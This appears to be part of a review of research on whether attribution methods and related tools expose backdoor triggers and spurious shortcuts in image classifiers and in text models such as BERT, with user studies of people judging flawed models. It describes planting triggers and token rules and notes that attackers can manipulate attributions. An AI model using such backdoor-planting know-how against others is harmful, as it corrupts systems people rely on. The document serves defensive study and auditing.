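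A weighted sum gives one score per class, and the target class should have an unusually low score. The test for this is

anomaly index = |score − median| / MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the classes' scores from their median. Suppose five classes score 5, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The median is 10, the distances are 5, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD is 1. The first class has an index of 5. Huang and colleagues treat a class as a probable target if its score is low and its index is above 2.

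| Model | Anomaly index |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no backdoor | 1.77 |
| Handwritten digits, triggers from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4 pixels | 3.64 to 6.67 |
| Traffic signs, no backdoor | 1.34 |
| Traffic signs, triggers from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels | 3.04 to 4.03 |
| Traffic signs, faint trigger over the whole image | 2.24 |

The method identified the correct target class every time. Neural Cleanse, a comparison method that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class, missed all the 14 × 14 triggers. These results support the finding from *Explainer Divergence Scores* that heatmaps of clean images can contain information about an artifact that is absent from those images.

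The table has only one clean model per dataset, which is far too few to estimate how often the method would flag a clean model. The researchers also weighted the three numbers differently for digits and traffic signs, and a buyer would have to choose the weights without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The method works best if the trigger is compact and always in the same place. The whole-image trigger passed the threshold only narrowly, and if a trigger's position varied, the bright area would probably be less persistent.

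### Februus: removing the trigger

Doan and colleagues designed Februus to clean every image before the model classifies it, because a self-driving car can't just reject a suspicious stop sign. Februus cuts out the area that Grad-CAM marks most strongly, and a generative network repaints the gap to match the surroundings. The developers set the size of the cut in advance, choosing the largest that lowers accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points.

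The tests of Februus covered everyday objects, faces and two sets of traffic signs. Februus cut the share of triggered images that the models assigned to the target class from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.65 percentage points. These figures measure how well Februus disables triggers, not how well it detects them. A user would get safer predictions but might never learn that the model has a backdoor.

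Doan and colleagues claim that Februus handles triggers that cover up to a quarter of the image. The trigger can be anywhere, but it must be small enough to cut out and repaint. Februus was less successful against a backdoor that worked only on photos of certain people. It reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 15%, and a larger cut would have lowered accuracy.

Attackers can also manipulate attributions, so good results against ordinary triggers don't guarantee protection against someone who knows the defence.

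### Seven methods on 36 models

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested attribution methods by planting backdoors in 36 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Half of the networks had one target class, with a grey square as the trigger, and the other half had eight, each with its own trigger.

Four of the seven methods use gradients: the gradient method, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies together the heatmaps from the previous two. The other three, LIME, occlusion and feature ablation, alter the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, and feature ablation changes groups of pixels.

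The researchers drew a box around the bright part of each heatmap and measured two things:

- Overlap is the area shared by this box and the trigger's box, divided by the total area that the two cover.
- The recovery rate is the share of images that the model classifies correctly after the researchers restore the original pixels inside the heatmap's box.

These are averages for the 18 networks with one target:

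| Method | Overlap | Recovery, 20 × 20 trigger | Recovery, 40 × 40 trigger | Recovery, 60 × 60 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.43 | 94% | 84% | 67% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 82% | 45% | 48% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 76% | 75% | 70% |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 67% | 64% | 47% |

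Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME was clearly the best at recovering images with small triggers, and it had the highest recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight targets. But the plain gradient method did better on the largest triggers, and LIME's average overlap was not especially high.

The two measures can differ widely for the same heatmap. If a 20 × 20 trigger lies inside a 50 × 50 box, the overlap is 400 / 2,500 = 0.16, but restoring the box removes the whole trigger. On ResNet-50 with a small trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM averaged an overlap of 0.16 and a recovery rate of 100%. Februus needs to remove the trigger but not outline it, which helps explain why it can work well with such a coarse method.

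In some cases, the model still chose the target class after the researchers restored most of the image area covered by the trigger. A nearly correct heatmap may therefore not be enough for a defender to disable the trigger. The result also weakens the benchmark, because if a model needs only part of the trigger, a correct heatmap could have low overlap with the full trigger.

### Comparison with an edge detector

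Lin and colleagues did not compare the methods with a trivial baseline. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used an edge detector, which ignores the model, as a baseline.

They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet:

| Type of trigger | Triggers | Share of images that switched to the target class |
|---|---|---|
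| Patch pasted at a random position | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the photo | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

The natural objects are the most realistic triggers, but also the ones on which the model relied least consistently.

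The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on the patches only, using this network and a VGG-19 with the same patch backdoors. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and a map of the patch's position. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient method, LIME and three others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. The tests favored the methods because every image contained the trigger.

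Occlusion's success conflicts with Lin and colleagues' results. Their largest triggers were almost the same size as these patches, and when they placed those triggers at random, occlusion's recovery rates were 9%, 15% and 55% on the three network designs. The different measures may explain part of the gap. The size and step of occlusion's sliding patch probably matter too, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have improved their results. A developer can't assume occlusion will work well with its default settings.

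### Faint and invisible triggers

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods on small everyday photos, traffic signs and ImageNet. The triggers included translucent watermarks and invisible changes that differed from image to image.

Their main test replaces the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image with those of its clean copy:

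x̂ = x̃ · (1 − S) + x · S,

where x̃ is the triggered image, x is the clean copy, and S is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the heatmap marks the trigger, restoring a few pixels should be enough to stop the model choosing the target class. The altered image is a mixture of two nearly identical pictures, so it looks much less unnatural than one with deleted pixels. They also measured the share of the trigger's pixels that were among the highest-scoring ones.

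Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which are both coarser. Gradient-based methods did best on the everyday photos, and methods related to integrated gradients did best on the traffic signs. Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion because of the computation they require and doubts about their reliability, so the results don't show which of those three is best.

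The methods did not locate the watermark more easily when it was more visible. The researchers suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger by adjusting its weights only a little. Most methods also did not consistently improve with a more visible artifact in the bird experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

Several methods also did well on the invisible triggers in small images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method can break a delicate pattern without finding all of it. On ImageNet, restoring pixels at random disabled the invisible triggers so easily that the researchers excluded that test. A person would also struggle to interpret a heatmap that correctly marked scattered pixels with no visible pattern.

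The results depended on settings that users often overlook. Gradient-based methods consistently did better when the researchers ignored the signs of the attribution scores. The results also depended on whether a method explained the model's raw class score or the probability calculated from it, although this difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Some disagreements between benchmarks may therefore come from settings rather than the methods.

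These benchmarks, too, mainly used convolutional networks rather than transformers, a newer design. More recent work also uses attributions to decide which layer of a backdoored network to repair. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of integrated gradients with the triggered image as the baseline and its clean copy as the input, so the trigger must already be known.

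### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

An ordinary heatmap can reveal a trigger only if the reviewer has an image that contains it. Synthesis tools try to reproduce the trigger without such an image by creating new images that push the model towards a chosen class. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones on all 12 backdoors.

A survey of 1,000 people tested nine tools, with 100 people seeing images from each tool and another 100 seeing images from all nine. For each backdoor, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, participants answered correctly no more than half the time with any single tool. The most successful tools included three that optimise patches to fool the model. One of these then searches for natural images with a similar effect. Participants who saw images from all nine tools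 had the highest average, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

None of the tools reliably helped people identify the whole-image styles. The benchmark did not test attribution methods on the styles, because it compared heatmaps with the position of a patch, and a style has no position.

Casper and colleagues argue that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution methods with less information, since they don't need an image containing the trigger. The comparison is indirect, because they scored heatmaps by correlation and synthesised images by people's answers. Someone with a set of photos containing the trigger might notice the repeated smiley without any tool.

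The survey was easier than a real search in two ways. The researchers ran the tools on the correct target class, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet model might have to try all 1,000 classes. Participants also had only eight answers to choose from, one of which was correct. The researchers add that models tend to learn backdoors unusually strongly, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find.

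## Tests and audits of text classifiers

Annotation artifacts are patterns that give away a text dataset's labels. The people who write the dataset introduce them by accident, whereas attackers plant backdoors deliberately. The best-known examples of artifacts come from natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction).

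### Labels hidden in the hypothesis

To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be nearly impossible without the premise, but the classifier labeled 67% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it labeled 52% to 54% correctly, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

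The workers apparently used quick ways to write hypotheses. They often wrote contradictions using words like "nobody" and "never", entailments using general words like "animal", and neutral sentences by adding a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors.

Gururangan and colleagues found all this without an attribution method. They withheld the premise, which should have been essential, and counted which words went with which label. But a cue in the dataset isn't necessarily one that a model uses, so they split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI models given both premise and hypothesis got 93.4% of the easy examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model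 used the same cues, although the hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons. The model clearly did more than use those cues, since the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition.

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't rule out that a model relies on spurious correlations either. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on its more difficult dataset, but the full model did little better on two of the dataset's three parts.

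### Audits of question answering

Word attributions have exposed cues that researchers had not planted. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the model also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A reader can see that a name shouldn't matter, and could test this by changing it.

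Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used integrated gradients for a larger audit in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). One of the models they audited answered questions about photos with 61.1% accuracy. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very". Integrated gradients gave the word "symmetrical" a low score, and the model still answered "very" when the researchers changed the word to "spherical".

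Across many questions, general words such as "what", "how" and "there" scored highest. The researchers therefore made meaningless phrases from these words and put them before every question. As a control, they tried phrases made of low-scoring words.

| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
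| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| None | 61.1% |

The control phrases are mostly shorter, which could explain part of the difference. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first did much more damage. This is good evidence that the attributions identified words with an unusual influence on the model.

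The audit's most quoted result is weaker. When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than 50% of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% with no question at all, so most of that accuracy came from the photo alone. The researchers also had to leave out questions that the model answered the same way without any text, because integrated gradients explains a change from the baseline and there was no change to explain. The question had no effect on those answers, and only the empty-question test could reveal this.

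The audit of a second model, which answers questions about tables, found a clearer shortcut. When asked which nation had won the most gold medals, the model selected the operation "first", which picks the top row. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. The model's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a set of altered tables.

### Planting a token rule

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which words should get the highest scores. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, give the example of a film review that mentions the name Eastwood. For the same prediction, one attribution method gave the name the highest score in the sentence and two others gave it the lowest. To find out which methods to trust, they devised a test with a known answer:

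1. Choose a rule that links certain tokens (words or pieces of words) to a label.
2. Copy random examples from a real dataset, insert the tokens and set each label according to the rule. Adding the copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
4. Test both models on new examples that all contain the tokens. The first should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
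5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens in these examples by their scores for the first model.
6. Check whether the planted tokens are at the top.

The researchers tried three rules, using made-up tokens that can be called A, B and C:

- Single token: A means "negative" and B means "positive".
- Token in context: A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B means "negative", and B before A means "positive".

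Real shortcuts can also involve several words. Earlier studies found that some film review classifiers rely mostly on a rating such as "3 out of 10" when the review contains one, although "3" alone gives no information about the film. For the two rules with more than one token, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a model couldn't rely on just one token.

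The study tested BERT and an LSTM on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or not. BERT is a language model that Google trained on large amounts of text and that developers adapt to particular tasks. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time. In step 4, the models trained on data containing the rule classified at least 99.7% of the examples correctly, while the others classified 50% correctly.

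The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. If a rule needs two tokens and a method ranks them 1st and 30th, precision is 0.5, because only one of them is in the top two. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
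| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best method depends on the model. The gradient with the L2 norm was nearly perfect for BERT but often found only one of the two tokens for the LSTM. Gradient × input found every single token for the LSTM but fewer than half for BERT. LIME was the most consistent, although it missed about a quarter of the tokens in the two harder rules.

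The first two rows of the table use the same method with a different final step. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, and the developer has to reduce it to one score. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3, 1, −1) for a planted token and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for an ordinary word. The mean is 0 for the planted token and 0.5 for the ordinary word, so the planted token ranks lower. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is about 4.5 for the planted token and 1 for the ordinary word. The mean may have done so badly because positive and negative values cancelled out. For BERT, the choice between the mean and the L2 norm mattered more than the choice between the gradient and LIME, though a developer could easily overlook it.

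The test favors the methods in some ways, since every test example contains the planted tokens and a reviewer would immediately notice a made-up token at the top of a list. High precision doesn't mean that a reviewer would understand the rule. For the ordered pair, a perfect method marks A and B in both positive and negative texts, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the scores that their order matters. The figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

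The second model in the test could also reveal false alarms. It never learned the rule, so a method that still ranks A and B highest for it would be reacting to unusual tokens, much as some image methods react to any visible watermark.

### Attention and rationale models

Some text models produce their own importance scores. A model with an attention mechanism gives each word a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and combines the words according to these weights. Developers therefore sometimes read the weights as an attribution.

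Zhou and colleagues tested attention on beer reviews with random labels, as in their bird experiments. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was more than 97% accurate, which it could only achieve by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than they would have if attention were spread evenly. A likely reason is that this model first passes the text through an LSTM, which mixes information from neighbouring words, so attending to "beer" can also give the model information about the "the" in front of it.

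In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were decoys, all changed to a randomly chosen article. One model attended only to the informative articles, which looked like a success. When the researchers trained the model ten more times, the pattern didn't persist, and some models gave the decoys a larger share of attention than their share of the words. A developer who trained the model only once might have drawn the wrong conclusion in either direction.

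Rationale models did better. In these models, a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those words, so an unselected word can't influence the classifier directly. In the first experiment, nearly all the rationale models picked out the articles almost perfectly. The exception tended to choose the first few words of the review, along with a few articles.

When decoys were present, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included decoys and missed some informative articles. These errors were worse in the models that Zhou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Selected decoys are especially misleading because they look just like the real cue, so a reviewer would have no reason to doubt them. Like Attri-Net, rationale models can't explain an existing classifier.

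### Length and overlap

All these methods score words, but some annotation artifacts, such as hypothesis length, aren't words. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, in any order, compared with 0.2% of the others.

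Suppose a model calls a hypothesis neutral if it is long, using the score

score = number of words − 9.

A 12-word hypothesis has a score of 3. If LIME makes its altered copies by deleting words, each deletion lowers the score by 1, so all 12 words get the same weight. If it replaces words with a placeholder instead, the length never changes and every word gets a weight of zero. Bastings and colleagues found that placeholders worked better than deletion for planted tokens, so a developer who followed their results would see no sign of this shortcut.

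A heatmap can look convincing even when the model relies only on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "Dogs are running", the heatmap for a model that only counts shared words would highlight "dogs", "are" and "running", but so might the heatmap for a sound model. The two models' predictions would differ on a hypothesis such as "A field is running through two dogs", which reuses nearly all of the premise's words but doesn't follow from it.

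HANS, a benchmark of such sentence pairs, measures this difference. *UNMASK* reports that BERT rejected only about 10% of the false hypotheses that rearranged the premise's words. RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, rejected 81% of these, but only 30% and 41% of two other kinds of false hypothesis with high word overlap.

### Influential training examples

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) looks for such artifacts in text using influence functions, which Adebayo and colleagues tested on images. If a model wrongly predicts entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise, the most influential training examples may be entailments with the same kind of repetition. Bastings and colleagues cite this paper when noting that word scores may not be enough to find artifacts beyond individual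 words, and they limited their own test to rules about tokens.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined influential examples with word scores to find artifacts. Training feature attribution, which found the red square in the sheep photos, does something similar for images. According to Bastings and colleagues, the method from Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked a planted token first only 12% to 13% of the time on short film reviews. They blame averaging the gradients into one score. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the mean gradient reached 0.41 in their own test with BERT on the same kind of reviews. Other differences between the experiments, such as how the tokens were planted, may also matter.

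### Proposing cues and testing them with edited text

UNMASK, a system by Ravuru and Srivastava, can test properties such as length and overlap because it represents each suspected cue as a short computer program instead of a set of highlighted words. A program can check, for instance, whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. The procedure has four stages:

1. A large language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes cues. The system tests and corrects the programs, then removes duplicates.
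2. A statistical test checks whether each cue goes with a particular label. The link has to appear in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The system screens the classifier on examples where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it. If "never" suggests contradiction, for example, it examines pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions. A classifier that relies on the word should call these contradictions unusually often.
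4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the label. The cue counts as verified if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 cues, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored highest after the statistical tests. All ten passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the final stage, which used edited texts, confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. By that standard, screening alone would have overstated the number of shortcuts.

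| Cue | Associated label | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −6.8 | BERT only |
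| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | neither |

The last cue had the strongest correlation with its label of all ten. A model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in its data, but this cue is a poor example, though Ravuru and Srivastava present it as proof. BERT's probability fell about as much as it did for some verified cues, and the test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

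The overlap result has a different weakness. An editor can reduce overlap only by rewording a sentence, and even a sound model may find a reworded entailment harder to recognise. Comparing these edits with rewordings that keep the overlap would help separate the effect of reduced overlap from the effect of rewording. The edits seem mostly accurate, since in a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue.

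Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to film reviews, where it proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent". None of the 13 cues they could test was verified. They consider this result correct because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to recognise. But long reviews often contain several negative words, so removing one may change little even if the classifier only counts them.

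The system also can't distinguish spurious cues from legitimate ones. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, it verified ten cues for both models. Several were words for race, religion or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic, but the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are legitimate evidence of toxicity. The estimated effects of individual cues are also likely to be too high, because the edits often removed several cues at once.

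Ravuru and Srivastava compare UNMASK with a simple ranking of single words by how strongly each is associated with a label. On CivilComments, the top ten words in that ranking were all insults, while UNMASK's cues included terms for six of the dataset's eight demographic groups. They don't compare UNMASK with an attribution method, so it's unclear from their results which would find more shortcuts. They also discuss an earlier method by Wang and colleagues (2022), which compares word attributions across datasets to look for shortcuts. They object that it needs a dataset without the artifact, which is rarely available when crowd workers wrote all the datasets in much the same way.

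### Large language models

These tests used BERT, RoBERTa or older designs, so they don't show how well attributions work on classifiers built on large language models. There is more evidence that such models can pass on artifacts through the data they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the hypothesis-only test on NLI examples written by language models and again found that many labels could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those from other language models than on SNLI. Different language models may therefore leave similar patterns, so a test set written by a second model could fail to reveal a shortcut learned from the first model's data.

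Datasets of people's choices between two answers, which developers use to train language models, can also contain artifacts. UNMASK found several in RewardBench2, a benchmark of such choices. In one part, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected, and in the part about safety, answers with apologetic language were usually preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any model on these cues, so the results are evidence only about the data. An apology may also be a legitimate sign of a good answer if the model should refuse the request.

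A shortcut in a large model could come from its original training or from a later stage. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would have performed without one stage of its training. They report that this can identify the stages associated with spurious correlations in toxicity detection. A developer would still need another method to find the words or patterns responsible.

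## Experiments with people judging defective models

Researchers test whether attributions help people judge a model by showing them its predictions with or without attributions. Depending on the experiment, participants decide whether the model is fit for use, predict its next answer, or make a decision about a patient. The results differ greatly between these tasks.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

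The best-known success is a small experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student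 had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment made the shortcut fairly easy to find. Both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on snow, which is probably why 12 students mentioned it before seeing any explanation. Asking the same questions twice may also have hinted that something was wrong, and no comparison group looked at the photos again without explanations. The students never judged a good classifier either, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would have made them suspicious of one too.

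Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Crowd workers compared two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The researchers trained one on the original data, which contained giveaways such as authors' names, and the other on a version with many of these giveaways removed.

| Training data | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on new web pages |
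|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the original test set would have chosen the wrong classifier. The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with at most six words for each of six documents, and were good at choosing the one that performed better on the web pages. They chose correctly more often when an algorithm picked a varied set of documents than when the documents were picked at random. However, they knew that one of the two classifiers was better, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

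### A larger husky experiment

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky test with stronger controls. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for this and two other tasks. Instead of asking about trust, they tested whether people had learned how the classifier behaves:

1. Participants study photos together with the classifier's answers. Some groups also see heatmaps.
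2. Participants predict the classifier's answers for new photos, this time without heatmaps.
3. The researchers divide each group's accuracy by that of the group that never saw heatmaps. They call the result utility, and a value above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

Each group had 30 people, and nobody was in more than one. As a control, one group saw maps of whatever stands out in a photo, which contain no information about the classifier. Colin and colleagues point out that the original husky study lacked this control. Without it, an improvement could mean only that people pay more attention when they see an extra picture.

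Averaged over three sessions, the group without heatmaps predicted the classifier's answers correctly 61.6% of the time. The Grad-CAM group reached 82.5%, which gives a utility of 1.34 (82.5 / 61.6). Occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20) also did well, while the uninformative maps had a utility of 0.95. This is much better evidence than the original study provided that people can learn about a shortcut from heatmaps, even if they know little about machine learning.

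*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same experiments and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak. The uninformative maps lowered average accuracy by about three points on the husky and wolf task and by about four on one of the other tasks, but raised it by one to two points on the third. With 30 people per group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

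### Quality testers at an imaginary company

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason, from a list or in their own words.

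| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on mislabelled images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the gradient method and SmoothGrad, the spurious model's median rating was two points lower than the normal model's, but with integrated gradients the medians were the same. Ratings of the spurious model also varied widely, and some participants recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people may not make reliable decisions with a method even when it marks a spurious background.

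The participants' reasons suggest that many of them noticed the problem. With each of the three methods, most participants said that the spurious model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They seem to have been unsure how serious this was.

For the other three bugs (mislabelled training images, a reset top layer and dog breeds that the model had never seen), however, participants rejected the models mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the heatmaps. The paper's general conclusion that people relied primarily on predictions therefore fits these bugs better than it fits the spurious background.

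Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dogs may have influenced this result. Many people can recognise a wrong breed without help, but they might depend more on heatmaps when judging a model that reads X-rays. The study also had no group that saw predictions without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to the low ratings of the spurious model.

### Testers with and without a warning

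In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues added that comparison group in a study with 200 people. They also told some randomly chosen participants that the models might rely on spurious signals. The participants rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale and saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
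|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad failed despite the lower rating, because they were testing whether people would reject the model. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the SmoothGrad group was undecided, and a company might well sell a model that its testers don't clearly reject. Only the group with both a warning and TCAV scores had a median rating below 3.

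In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) reads both Adebayo studies more favourably than the researchers did, as evidence that heatmaps help. People who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model and more willing to recommend a normal one. She and the researchers mainly disagree about how large an effect has to be to count as success.

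SmoothGrad's one-point advantage isn't strong evidence for the favourable reading, because the group without explanations showed a one-point difference in the wrong direction. After a warning, that group's median was 3 for the normal model and 4 for the spurious one.

The paper presents its results as a test of explanations used by practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners. Another 50 reported major familiarity with the field, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. The medians combine all these groups, so they may understate what specialists could do.

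### Clinicians and biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA* that tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased diagnostic model, as some regulators had hoped. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

Each clinician received up to nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without a model's prediction and served as the baseline. Three came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231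 to see the predictions alone.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

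Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how much their accuracy changed from this baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

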